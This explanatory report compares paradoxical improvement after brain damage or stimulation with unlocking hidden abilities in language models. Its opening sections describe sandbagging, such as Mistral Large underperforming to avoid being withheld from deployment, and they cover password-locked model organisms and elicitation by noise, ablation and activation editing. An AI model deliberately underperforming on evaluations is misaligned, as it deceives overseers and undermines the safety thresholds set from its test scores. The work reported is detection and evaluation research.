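# Can removing or suppressing parts of an AI model unlock capabilities it was hiding?

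## What does it mean for a brain or a model to hide an ability?

Damage to part of a brain usually impairs some ability, and damage to an artificial neural network usually lowers its test scores, but there are exceptions. When a person performs better after a lesion (damage to part of the brain from injury, stroke, disease or surgery) that should have made them worse, neurologists call it paradoxical facilitation. AI researchers have seen something similar in language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model's score sometimes goes up after researchers remove a component or disturb the model's internal numbers.

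*Unilateral spatial neglect recovery after sequential strokes* (Vuilleumier, 1996) describes a patient who developed severe neglect, a condition in which a person stops noticing one side of space, after a stroke in the right parietal lobe. The neglect abruptly disappeared after a second stroke, in the left frontal lobe. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues tested Mistral Large on 30 grade-school maths problems. They had planted a note among its files, written as if by the developers, warning that a model that did too well would not go into service. Mistral Large got 66.6% of the problems right. The researchers then added small random numbers to its weights, and two of the altered copies got all 30 right.

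One possible explanation for both cases is that the ability was there all along, something suppressed it, and the damage removed whatever was suppressing it. This may be right for one case, for both or for neither. It is hard to tell, largely because it is unclear what "there all along" means.

### Performance and capability

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system knows, its competence, from what it does on a given occasion, its performance. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied it to AI. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb, so that one slip is poor evidence of their competence in English.

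Test results therefore mislead in both directions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which asks what somebody with mistaken information will do. A child may fail because she doesn't understand the wording, and a language model may fail because it can't answer in the required format. The model may still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one, which the formatted answer alone doesn't show.

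For AI systems, the usual word is "capability". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word "reliably" excludes lucky guesses, but it is not obvious what trying amounts to for a language model. A workable substitute is to define a capability as whatever the model can do under some reasonable method of drawing it out. This definition depends on which methods count as reasonable. A prompt that contains the answers will raise any model's score without showing that the model has the capability, and a long course of new training may simply teach the skill. A clearer instruction has neither problem. Most of the methods relevant here fall somewhere between these extremes, so a rise in the score needs interpreting.

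A low score has three possible explanations. The first is that the ability is *absent*. Someone who speaks only English does not understand Mandarin, and no change of mood, incentive or brain chemistry will make them understand it.

The ability may be *latent*, meaning that the system supports it but does not show it in normal use, for whatever reason. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But Firestone notes that when psychologists show them puppet shows, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know that things fall, but poor motor control keeps them from showing it in their behaviour.

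An ability may also be *withheld*, a special case of latency in which the system shows the ability in one condition and suppresses it in another. For example, a golfer might play badly in ordinary rounds to keep a generous handicap, then play well in a tournament. This definition does not require a conscious plan, so it can be applied to language models even though nobody knows how to check them for one.

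Mistral Large fits the withheld case quite well. Tice and colleagues measured its ordinary performance by also running it with the opposite note, that a *poor* score would keep it out of service. In the underperforming runs, the model's written reasoning gave the threat to its deployment as the reason for answering wrongly. The stroke patient's ability can be called "latent" at most, and even that is an inference. The sudden recovery supports it, because relearning takes time. However, Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference*, list two explanations for such cases. The second lesion may remove an inhibition, or it may set off a period of fresh learning in the surrounding tissue, in which case part of the recovered ability would be new.

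### Two kinds of network

Neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, signal to one another through excitatory connections, which make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. Normal function depends on the balance between the two, both within and between regions. Whole regions can also inhibit each other. *Paradoxical Facilitation of Attention in Healthy Humans* (Fecteau, Pascual-Leone and Théoret, 2006) reviews the rivalry model of neglect, in which the two hemispheres inhibit each other, so weakening one releases the other. An ability can therefore fail because the tissue that supports it has died, or because intact tissue is receiving too much inhibition from elsewhere.

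A language model is a program that takes in text, split into words or word fragments called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its *weights* are the strengths of the connections between its units. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes anew for each input. Some experiments in this report change the weights, and others change only the activations.

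Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the anatomy. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many attention heads, small units that gather information from earlier positions in the text and copy it to the current one, and a feedforward block, which processes each position separately. Layers do not replace the vector. They add to it:

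vector after the layer = vector before the layer + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feedforward block

This running sum is the *residual stream*, and the model computes its prediction from the final total. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can delete one head's term and keep the others, although every later layer will then compute from a slightly different input. A term can also make the right answer less likely. Transformers have no inhibitory cells, but one part can still work against another. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* describes a paradoxical lesion effect in a network of 19 artificial neurons. The connections were fixed, so the network could not relearn, and competition between units was enough to produce the effect.

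Developers train a model in two broad stages (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and picks up most of its general knowledge. In post-training, developers fine-tune this base model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. This stage shapes how the model answers and leads it to refuse certain requests. So a model may learn something in pretraining and then learn in post-training not to show it. Developers can cause this by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may leave a model that still has the knowledge but underperforms on tests of it.

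### Ways of interfering

Lesions are the oldest and least precise tool for studying what parts of the brain do. Researchers can't choose where a stroke occurs or reverse the damage. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* lists three drawbacks of drawing conclusions from lesions: single patients are a weak basis for general claims, the method assumes that functions have definite locations, and the injured brain reorganises itself. Because of this reorganisation, the brain a neurologist tests may differ from the original in more than the damaged part.

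Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) avoids some of these problems. Magnetic pulses pass through the skull and briefly change activity in a patch of cortex, which Fecteau and colleagues call a virtual lesion. The experimenter picks the site, the volunteers are healthy, and the effect wears off, so the same person can do the task with and without it. TMS is still only modestly precise, because a patch of cortex contains many neurons with different functions. The direction of the effect can also vary. *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* allows that stimulation may either temporarily inhibit a region or free it from inhibition.

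An experimenter can intervene in a language model far more precisely than any neurologist can in a brain. *Ablation* switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) zeroed selected attention heads only at the last token before the answer and left all the weights unchanged.

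At the other extreme, adding noise targets no particular part of the model. Tice and colleagues added random numbers drawn from a bell curve to the weights, widening the curve in small steps from 0 to 0.01. Beyond that, the models' output stopped making sense. When the method works, it is because the noise happens to disrupt the suppression before it disrupts the ability.

A more delicate method sets part of an activation to a chosen value. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, write the operation as

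h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v

Here h is the activation vector and v is a direction of length one, which the researchers find by comparing the model's average activations when it answers well and when it underperforms. The product h·v measures how far the activation extends along that direction. The formula replaces this amount with t\*, the amount typical of good answers. Ablating the direction is the special case t\* = 0, and zero is not always a neutral choice. In one small model, h·v was −28 when the model was underperforming and +68 when it was not. Because the edit uses the same t\* for every question, it cannot supply the answers, which helps when testing whether the model already had them.

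Finally, retraining changes the weights using new examples. It is powerful enough that an improvement may come from teaching the model an ability rather than revealing a hidden one. Taylor and colleagues took models that were hiding an ability and restored their full performance by training them on a single correct demonstration, which is surely too little to teach a subject. But the same training sometimes improved models that were hiding nothing.

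The interventions on models are all reversible, unlike a brain lesion. An edit to the activations lasts for one run. A change to the weights is permanent in the altered copy, but the researcher keeps the original file and can test both versions on the same question.

### Sandbagging and the recovery score

*Sandbagging* is a model's strategic underperformance on an evaluation. Tice and colleagues use "strategic" to mean that the low score is deliberate, whether the developers arranged it, perhaps to escape regulation, or the model itself caused it. Niyigaba and colleagues distinguish sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. It is harder to notice than a refusal because a sandbagged answer looks like ignorance.

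Sandbagging is hard to study because nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model's true score would be. Researchers therefore build *model organisms*, which are models they deliberately give an unwanted behaviour so that they can check their findings against a known answer. The most common kind for this purpose is the password-locked model, which researchers train to perform well only when the prompt contains a set string. With the password, the model is in its *honest condition* and answers as well as it can.

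The password proves that the ability exists. Taylor and colleagues required each of their locked models to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on some task, with a statistically significant difference, and they banned any password that hinted at how to solve the task. If a meaningless string restores the score, the model already had the ability and was withholding it. Experiments on these models can't show whether sandbagging that arose on its own would look the same inside a model. Taylor and colleagues suspect that locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

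*Elicitation* is the general name for getting a model to show its full capability, whether by a better prompt, an edit to its activations or further training. To score an attempt, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, use a measure called recovery, the share of the gap between suppressed and honest accuracy that the intervention closes:

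R = (accuracy after intervention − suppressed accuracy) / (honest accuracy − suppressed accuracy)

Suppose a locked model scores 25% without its password and 85% with it, and zeroing some attention heads raises the locked score to 70%. Then R = (70 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 45/60 = 0.75. An R of 0 means the intervention didn't change the score, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. R can fall below 0 if the intervention lowers the score, or rise slightly above 1.

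The measure has two limits. First, R is noisy when the gap between the suppressed and honest scores is small. If the gap is only four points, a one-point change by chance moves R by 0.25. The more serious limit is that the formula requires the honest accuracy, which researchers know for a model organism but not for a new model they only suspect of hiding an ability. With such a model, they can see that a score rose, but not what fraction of the hidden ability they have reached.

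The locked model in the example starts at 25%, which is also the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it looks exactly like a model that never learned the subject. Cruder suppression is easier to spot. Le and colleagues trained a model that scored 85% normally and 4% when the prompt suggested an evaluation. To score that far below chance, a model has to identify the right answers and avoid them.

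Developers and governments use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what precautions a model needs, and a test that measures only the suppressed score understates what the model can do. Le and colleagues therefore treat the result of an ordinary prompt-based test as a lower bound on capability. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on questions about hazardous biology. The model in the example scores 25% and is released without them, though anyone who has the password, or finds another way around the lock, can get it to score 85%. Zeroing the attention heads would have raised its score to 70%, which is above the threshold but still 15 points below what it can do.

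## Which abilities have improved after brain damage?

In 1996 the neuropsychologist Narinder Kapur reviewed the published cases of paradoxical facilitation and divided them into two kinds. In *restorative* cases, a person or animal has already lost some function, and a second injury returns it towards normal. In *enhancing* cases, patients do better than healthy people at something.

If a function returns after a second brain injury, the patient certainly had it once, but it's unclear whether it survived the first injury or had to be relearned. A patient who outperforms healthy people may never have had the ability before. They may have learned it since the injury, or lost a habit that lowers scores on the test.

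In *Positive Clinical Neuroscience*, Kapur, Cole and colleagues (2013) renamed both groups, as "double-hit recovery" and "lesion facilitation", and added a third for people whose cognitive loss has a welcome long-term effect. For example, some patients who can't remember the accident that injured them have fewer intrusive memories of it later, though other studies have not found this. Nobody in the third group has become better at a task, so it has little bearing on hidden abilities.

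### The Sprague effect

The strongest evidence that brain damage can restore a lost ability comes from cats. In cats, as in humans, each side of the brain deals mainly with the opposite half of the visual field. The visual cortex, at the back of the brain, analyses what the eyes take in. The superior colliculi, a pair of small bumps on the roof of the midbrain, turn the eyes and head towards things.

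James Sprague, an anatomist at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* that he and Thomas Meikle removed one colliculus from cats in the early 1960s. The cats ignored everything in the opposite half of space and circled towards the damaged side, but both problems eased within a few weeks. Sprague also studied cats missing, on one side, the visual areas of the cortex known at the time. These cats also ignored the opposite half of space, then recovered a good deal. When he then removed the colliculus on the same side, they lost that recovery permanently, so that colliculus had evidently been making up for the missing cortex.

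In the experiment he published in 1966, Sprague made the first lesion much larger, removing all the visual cortex on one side. If he removed it on the right, the cat behaved as if blind to everything on its left, and it did not recover. Sprague then removed the *left* colliculus. Although the cat now had two brain injuries, it started turning towards things on its left again. He got the same result by leaving both colliculi in place and cutting the commissure, the bundle of fibres that joins them.

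Sprague concluded that the two colliculi inhibit each other, so that the animal turns one way at a time. The cortical lesion upsets this balance. The right colliculus is intact, but it receives constant inhibition from the left and can't function until the source is removed.

Sprague was right about the inhibition, but it didn't come from cells in the left colliculus, as the 2024 review *Seeing without a Scene* explains. Researchers injected the left colliculus with ibotenic acid, which kills nerve cells but spares the fibres that pass between them. The cells died, but the cat stayed blind on its left. So the recovery must depend on cutting fibres that run through the colliculus from elsewhere. These fibres start in the substantia nigra, a deeper part of the midbrain, and some cross the midline to inhibit the colliculus on the other side. Sprague did some of this later work himself, with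 Steve Wallace and Alan Rosenquist, and gave up his original account.

The revised circuit leaves one result unexplained. *Disinhibition of the superior colliculus restores orienting to visual stimuli* (1997) reports that directly releasing the right colliculus from inhibition restores orienting, but destroying the substantia nigra on the same side doesn't, even though it also strongly inhibits that colliculus. Release from inhibition is probably the right general explanation, but which inhibition is removed seems to matter.

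A cat may recover after a second operation because it has had time to relearn, and a lesion experiment can't easily rule that out. Cooling can, because it switches tissue off only while the tissue is cold. In *Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield*, two cats had lost all the visual cortex on one side. When the experimenters cooled a strip of cortex in the opposite hemisphere, the cats oriented almost normally to objects anywhere in the half of space where they had been blind. Cooling two neighbouring areas had no effect. The sample was tiny, but each cat served as its own control, and relearning would not appear and disappear with cooling. The ability to orient was latent in these cats, because the circuits for it had survived the first injury but the rest of the brain kept them from working.

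The second lesion also does harm, because a cat that loses its left colliculus starts to ignore things on its right. *Ibotenic acid lesions of the superior colliculus*, a study of 20 cats, shows this trade-off most clearly, with the two injuries in the opposite order. Nine cats lost the cells of one colliculus and were blind in the opposite half of the visual field for 16.6 weeks on average. The experimenters then removed the visual cortex opposite the damaged colliculus from some of them. Those cats regained sight in the blind half but immediately went blind in the other half.

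The gain was also narrow, since the cats got back the ability to turn towards things, which is only part of seeing. However, Sprague later found that cutting the commissure helped cats use the damaged side of the brain to recognise shapes they had learned with the healthy side. He attributed this to better attention.

It is less clear whether primates show the same effect. In *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) studied two macaques. They silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex, and recorded from 115 neurons in the colliculus on the same side. The neurons' responses to pictures fell by 98%, from 43.3 to 0.8 spikes per second. For 31 neurons, they then also silenced the opposite colliculus. Under Sprague's original account, the responses should have at least partly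 returned, but they did not.

This is good evidence against simple rivalry between the colliculi, but weaker evidence against the Sprague effect. If the injections silenced cells and spared passing fibres, as ibotenic acid does, then the revised circuit also predicts no recovery. The two studies also differed in method. Katz and colleagues measured neurons' firing within a single session, whereas Sprague observed animals' behaviour after permanent damage. Katz and colleagues point out that monkeys with long-standing damage to the visual cortex do have visual activity in the colliculus, perhaps because the surviving pathways grow stronger over weeks or months. If so, some of the visual ability a primate regains after such an injury is newly developed.

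### Second injuries in people

Kapur and colleagues credit Weddell (2004) with the first report of the Sprague effect in a human. The patient had a tumour in the midbrain and began to neglect the left side of space after damage to the right frontal lobe. When the tumour spread into the left superior colliculus, the patient started orienting to both sides again. But the tumour kept growing, and the patient came to neglect the right side instead.

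Vuilleumier's stroke patient, who neglected the left side of space until the second stroke, may belong here too. The crossed fibres that matter in cats carry signals from the frontal eye field, a patch of frontal cortex that helps control gaze, to the opposite colliculus. The second stroke, in the left frontal lobe, could therefore have weakened the inhibition on the right colliculus. One case can't confirm this, and neglect often improves by itself in the weeks after a stroke. The main evidence that the second stroke was responsible is how abruptly the change came. The patient regained attention to one side of space, but a left frontal stroke is harmful in most other respects.

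Some other cases involve movement. Kapur, Cole and Manly (2013), in *The paradoxical brain*, describe a 67-year-old telegrapher who had given up writing because it set off painful cramps in his right hand. Years later, a stroke damaged his left striatum, a structure deep in the brain. His right side became weak and numb, but the cramp disappeared. Ten months later he could use chopsticks normally again, and the cramp had not returned. This case is fairly convincing because the benefit outlasted the weakness. The case of a 75-year-old dentist is less clear. Both his hands shook until strokes on the right side of his brain stopped the tremor in his left hand. His left arm and leg stayed weak, so the tremor may have stopped because he moved the arm less.

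Both men gained better control over a movement they already knew how to make. Surgeons sometimes aim for a similar effect. In severe epilepsy, they may cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the brain's hemispheres, so that seizures starting on one side can't spread to the other.

Doctors publish these accidental cases because they are surprising, while hardly anyone writes up a patient whose second stroke made matters worse, as second strokes usually do. So the reports show that this kind of recovery can happen, but not how often, and in any one of them the timing could be a coincidence. Even Kapur and colleagues speak of only "a few well-documented cases". A treatment that worked by the same route would be better evidence, and researchers have tried to relieve neglect by stimulating the healthy hemisphere. *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuo-spatial function*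 (Valero-Cabré, Toba and colleagues, 2019) reviews the work on cats and humans and leaves open whether theories of rivalry between the hemispheres lead to efficient rehabilitation after a stroke.

### Matchsticks and the frontal lobes

The best-designed study of improvement after brain damage began with a prediction. *Better without (lateral) frontal cortex* (Reverberi, Toraldo and colleagues, 2005) started from a theory that the lateral frontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, narrows down the responses a person considers for a task. This usually helps, but someone with damage there might be more likely to solve a puzzle whose solution most people rule out without thinking.

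Their puzzles were false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which the solver has to correct by moving a single stick. An easy one is IV = III + III. Move the first stick of the IV to the other side of the V, and it becomes VI = III + III. The hardest kind looks like this:

VI = VI + VI

The solution is to lay the upright stick of the plus sign flat, which turns the plus into a second equals sign and gives VI = VI = VI. Most people try to change the numbers, and it doesn't occur to them that an equation can have two equals signs or that the plus sign is made of matchsticks too.

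Reverberi and colleagues gave the task to 35 patients, each with a single area of damage visible on a scan, and to 23 healthy people of similar age. Among the patients with lateral frontal damage, 82% solved the hardest problems, compared with 43% of the healthy people. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

This study avoids the main problem with case reports because the researchers chose patients by the location of their brain damage and predicted the result beforehand. But the study is small. The 43% represents ten people, and the 82% comes from only part of the patient group. Nobody had tested the patients before they were injured, so the study compares different people, and a few unusually good puzzle-solvers among the patients would have noticeably changed the result. Another laboratory could check the finding by trying the same puzzles on new patients.

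If the result holds, the patients' higher accuracy probably came from a change of strategy. They tried a move that other people had excluded, but did not become better at arithmetic. The solution was latent in the 13 healthy people who failed, in the sense that they presumably knew everything they needed, since anyone who sees the answer understands it at once.

A person who can't narrow down their options will do badly at most things that need planning or concentration. This harm is easy to miss because the matchstick task is one of the rare tasks where it doesn't hurt performance. Frontal damage also doesn't seem to make people more inventive in general. Studies that gave creativity tests to groups of patients with prefrontal damage have mostly found them impaired, although many of those studies grouped patients by broad brain regions and could have missed a benefit confined to a small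 area.

### Aphasia and lies

The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a ward of patients with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, laughing at a televised speech by Ronald Reagan. They could not follow the words, but Sacks thought they could tell from Reagan's face and voice that he was insincere. The psychologist Nancy Etcoff and three colleagues tested this idea and published the results in *Nature* in 2000.

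Harvard Gazette's *Researchers face up to liars* (2000) describes the experiment. Viewers watched videos of ten nurses, each saying that she felt happy and relaxed while she watched a pleasant nature film. This was true half the time. The rest of the time, she was watching footage of amputations and burn victims and trying to look serene, because she had heard that her supervisors would judge her composure. The viewers could see the nurse but not the film, and had to decide whether she was lying. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

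The viewers were ten people with aphasia from damage to the left side of the brain, ten with damage to the right side and normal language, ten healthy people, and 48 MIT students. The researchers matched all the groups except the students for age, sex and IQ. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that the aphasic patients could not understand full sentences at conversational speed. They still got 73% right when they judged by facial expressions alone, and 60% when they used both the face and speech. Everyone else was right about half the time.

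The patients with right-sided damage did no better than the healthy viewers, so brain damage in general can't explain the result. The patients with aphasia were more accurate, but the same damage had impaired their ability to follow a conversation. They also weren't better at reading faces in every respect, since people with aphasia are no better than others at recognising simple emotions such as fear or sadness.

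On the whole, Etcoff's study looks more like evidence that aphasic patients had learned a new skill than that brain damage had uncovered an old one. Etcoff raised the possibility that everyone can spot liars but that listening to the words gets in the way. Her team made a quick test of this by turning the sound off, and the healthy viewers did no better. If the words had been masking a skill they already had, silence should have helped at least a little. The Independent also reported that one patient who had only recently become aphasic scored no better than healthy people. Perhaps the others had learned to read faces during months or years of relying mostly on them. But one patient is very little evidence, and Etcoff thought that healthy people might improve with training.

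It also rests on ten patients. When Kapur and colleagues reviewed the field 13 years later, they still cited only the original experiment for the effect, and they left open whether it was due to practice, freedom from distraction or a deeper reorganisation of the brain. Other kinds of brain damage have the opposite effect. UCSF's *Inability to Detect Sarcasm, Lies May Be Early Sign of Dementia* (2011) reports that some patients with degenerative brain disease lose the ability to detect lies, and links this to deterioration in particular brain regions.

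### When the test rewards the deficit

Several smaller findings have a simpler explanation: a poor memory reduces some of the errors that a normal memory predictably produces. When healthy people draw a photograph from memory, they tend to include more of the background than the photograph showed. Patients with amnesia do this less, so their drawings are more accurate. They are also less likely to falsely remember a word that resembles the words on a list but wasn't on it. And they can do better than healthy people on learning tasks that require forgetting what was learned in earlier rounds. The patients score higher in all these cases, but it would be odd to say that they have gained an ability.

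Kapur and colleagues also mention patients with damage to the amygdala or the orbitofrontal cortex, regions involved in emotion, who took risks more successfully than other people. The damage may have changed their motivation. People who mind losing less will do well in games that reward risk-taking and badly in games that reward caution.

The case of a patient called CK is harder to explain away. A head injury had left him unable to recognise most objects by sight and had impaired his reading. When shown a painting of a wood with faces hidden among the rocks and trees, he found the faces more easily than healthy people did. Moscovitch and colleagues, who studied him in 1997, argued that in other people, recognising the rocks and trees competes with recognising the faces. CK's face recognition may have been no better than before his injury, but free of competition from object recognition.

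### New artists and acquired savants

The most famous cases of improvement are also the weakest evidence. In 1998 the neurologist Bruce Miller and colleagues described five people who took up visual art or became much better at it while they had frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys the frontal and temporal lobes. In four of the five, the damage was mainly in the temporal lobes, and the outer part of the frontal lobes was relatively intact. The patients' language and social behaviour deteriorated while their art improved.

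It is not clear how much of this was improved ability. Many such patients work at their art compulsively, for hours a day, and most people who did that would get better at drawing. A disease that makes people stop worrying about what others think may also reveal an interest they had never pursued. The disease may therefore have increased their motivation, with ordinary practice later improving their skill. Researchers have no drawings made under test conditions before the illness to compare with the later ones, and judgments of artistic merit are hard to standardise. Most people with the disease do not become artists, and groups of patients have generally done worse than healthy people on creativity tests.

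Patients with semantic dementia, the form of the disease in which people lose the meanings of words and objects, have outperformed healthy people at visual search (finding a target among distractors). This result is less striking but more solid because the difference was measured on a defined task, though here too there are no scores from before the illness.

Acquired savants are people who develop a striking skill after a head injury or illness. Orlando Serrell was hit on the head by a baseball when he was ten, and later found that he could give the day of the week for any date since the accident, and often the weather too. Researchers usually hear about such cases years later, from the person or a journalist, when the person has had plenty of time to practise. People with uninjured brains can also learn to work out days of the week from a short set of rules. Remembering the weather is more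 impressive, but nobody had tested Serrell's memory before the accident.

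## Can suppressing part of a healthy brain improve performance?

Hardly any of the patients who showed surprising abilities had taken the relevant tests before their injury, so nobody can say how much the damage contributed. Brain stimulation largely avoids this problem because healthy volunteers can take the same test before stimulation, right after it, and once its effects have worn off.

### Pulses, currents and shams

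A TMS machine sends a short, strong electric current through a coil held against the scalp. The magnetic field around the coil changes so quickly that it produces a small current in the cortex below, which makes neurons fire. A strong enough pulse over the motor cortex makes a muscle in the opposite hand twitch. Researchers set the dose using the *motor threshold*, the lowest intensity that produces a measurable twitch on about half of pulses.

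A single TMS pulse disturbs the cortex for a fraction of a second. For a longer effect, researchers give many pulses in a row. Two of these protocols are called "inhibitory". Slow repetitive TMS delivers about one pulse per second, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Continuous theta burst stimulation delivers five bursts per second, each of three rapid pulses, usually for 40 seconds. They are called inhibitory because of their effect in the motor cortex, where a test pulse given afterwards tends to produce a smaller twitch than before. Researchers may stimulate before the task ("offline") or during it ("online").

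Some of the best-known studies used a different method, transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak current between two wet sponge electrodes on the head. The current is supposed to make neurons slightly more excitable under the positive electrode and slightly less excitable under the negative one, though it doesn't make them fire.

The TMS coil clicks loudly, taps the scalp and sometimes makes the face twitch, which could make a volunteer more alert or distract them. Experimenters therefore include a *sham* condition, which imitates the experience without stimulating the brain. They may tilt the coil away from the head or use a placebo coil that only clicks. With direct current, they can switch on the real current, let the volunteer feel it tingle, and quietly turn it down after 30 seconds. Sham TMS is harder to make convincing, because real pulses feel different from sham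 ones. A stronger control is to stimulate a second site that should have nothing to do with the task. If that also improves the score, the improvement isn't specific to the first site.

### Attention after parietal suppression

In the rivalry model of neglect, the brain's hemispheres inhibit each other. If so, suppressing the parietal cortex on one side of a healthy brain should weaken attention to the opposite side of space and strengthen attention to the same side.

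Claus Hilgetag, Hugo Théoret and Alvaro Pascual-Leone tested this prediction in 2001. Volunteers looked at the centre of a screen and reported whether a small, faint target had flashed on the left, on the right, on both sides or not at all. They did this before and after ten minutes of slow pulses over the parietal cortex of one hemisphere. After the pulses, when targets appeared on both sides, volunteers more often missed the one opposite the stimulated hemisphere. Patients with parietal damage make the same kind of error, which neurologists call extinction. The volunteers' attention to the same side as the stimulated hemisphere improved significantly, according to the summary in *Right Parietal rTMS Induces Bidirectional Effects of Selective Attention upon Object Integration*.

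The volunteers gained on one side and lost on the other, much like Sprague's cats after their second lesion. A later study found clearer evidence of the loss than of the gain. Petitet, Noonan and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the inter-hemispheric competition account of visual extinction with combined TMS/fMRI*, gave Hilgetag's task to five people, adjusting the size of the targets until each person correctly reported about half of the double ones. Slow pulses over the right parietal cortex changed which errors people made but not their overall accuracy. Before stimulation, people who saw only one of two targets had usually seen the left one, and afterwards this bias disappeared. The shift only just reached statistical significance, on a test that looked for a change in one direction. When Petitet and colleagues repeated the task with 12 people in a brain scanner, they found no change in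 behaviour, but those volunteers had no clear leftward bias for the pulses to remove.

Other parietal experiments have mostly worsened performance. In *1-Hz Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation over the Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2016) tested 50 healthy people and found that slow pulses on the right, but not the left, delayed their responses to a target even when a cue had told them where to look. In *The compensatory dynamic of inter-hemispheric interactions in visuospatial attention*, suppressing the left side made people less accurate at tracking objects in both halves of the visual field. In *rTMS over bilateral inferior parietal cortex induces decrement of spatial sustained attention*, stimulating the lower part of either parietal lobe made performance on a spatial task decline over time. These experiments used different tasks from Hilgetag's, so their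 results don't contradict a gain on the stimulated side, but they make it unlikely that parietal suppression improves attention in general.

### Savant skills

Allan Snyder, a researcher at the University of Sydney, made the much bolder claim in *Explaining and inducing savant skills* (2009) that savant abilities are latent in everyone. In his theory, the brain takes in raw detail, but we lose conscious access to most of it once we recognise what we are looking at. For example, when we see a horse, we lose access to the exact shapes we would need to draw one. Snyder thought that suppressing the left anterior temporal lobe, which helps store the meanings of words and objects, would restore access to the detail. He chose this site partly because some acquired savants have damage there.

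His team published its first test as *Savant-like skills exposed in normal people by suppressing the left fronto-temporal lobe* (2003). Eleven male students received 15 minutes of slow pulses. They drew a dog, a horse or a face from memory before, during and just after stimulation, and again 45 minutes later, with one minute each time. The drawing style of four students changed markedly. Two of those four also became better at proofreading, noticing a repeated "the" they had previously missed in a familiar proverb.

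Eight of the students also had a sham session, but only two of the four whose drawings changed were among them. Snyder's theory also predicts more accurate detail, and a drawing can change in style without becoming more accurate. The proofreading result is easier to interpret, since a person either spots the extra word or doesn't, but it comes from two people.

Snyder's strongest result comes from a 2006 experiment on estimating numbers. Twelve volunteers guessed how many dots they saw when shown between 50 and 150 for a second and a half, too briefly to count them. Each made 20 guesses before the pulses, 20 immediately after and 20 an hour later. Ten of the 12 guessed more accurately immediately after the pulses, and eight of those ten got worse again an hour later. None of the eight showed this rise and fall in the sham session.

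Snyder put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 1,000, which is roughly right. If the pulses did nothing, a person would do best in the middle of three rounds a third of the time, and would do so with real pulses but not with sham pulses two-ninths of the time. The chance of at least eight of 12 people showing this pattern is about 1 in 800. But the calculation assumes that the researchers chose this pattern before they saw the data. They could have counted an improvement in several other ways, and each would have made it more likely that they would find one by chance.

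If the result is real, it is one of the better examples of a latent ability, because people don't learn to estimate dots in 15 minutes and then forget how an hour later. A related experiment on false memories is weaker evidence. People who learn a list such as "bed, rest, tired" often remember "sleep" as well. After left temporal stimulation, fourteen volunteers made 36% fewer of these errors and remembered the real words as well as before. But the errors depend on noticing what the words have in common, so suppressing a region that handles meaning should reduce them. As with the amnesic patients, a deficit can improve scores on this kind of test.

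Another Australian group, Young, Ridding and Morrell, investigated the savant theory in *Switching skills on by turning off part of the brain* (2004). They tested a range of skills in 17 people and reported that five improved during stimulation, in areas including memory, drawing, mathematics and calendar calculating. This gives Snyder some support, but the other 12 did not improve, and when each person takes several tests, a few people are likely to do better on some of them by luck.

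Snyder called the evidence preliminary and asked independent researchers to replicate it. He also suggested that many factors could prevent slow pulses from bringing out the skills, which might explain why the skills don't appear in everyone. That may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because any failure could be attributed to one of those factors. A convincing replication would test many more people, stimulate a second site, and have judges score the drawings without knowing when they were made.

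### Insight puzzles and direct current

Snyder and his colleague Richard Chi then turned to insight puzzles. They used direct current instead of TMS, with the negative electrode over the left anterior temporal lobe and the positive one over the right. They intended to suppress the left side and excite the right, so even a reliable gain would not show whether suppression contributed to it.

*Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation*, the first of their two studies, used the matchstick equations that Reverberi and colleagues had given to patients with frontal damage. Chi and Snyder's 60 volunteers first worked through 27 problems that could all be solved by changing an X into a V, so that they would get stuck in that way of thinking. They then tried the problem whose solution is to turn the plus sign into an equals sign. Four of the 20 people in the sham group solved it within six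 minutes, compared with 12 of the 20 who received the intended stimulation.

A third group of 20 received current in the opposite direction and did no better than the sham group. This is a good control because both directions feel the same. However, the stimulation helped just as much with an easier problem, which 85% solved with the intended current and 45% with sham, whereas the patients with frontal damage had an advantage only on the hardest problems. The stimulation therefore seems to have done something broader than free people from a habit, which was the idea that inspired the experiment. Chi and Snyder accepted that several mechanisms could be responsible.

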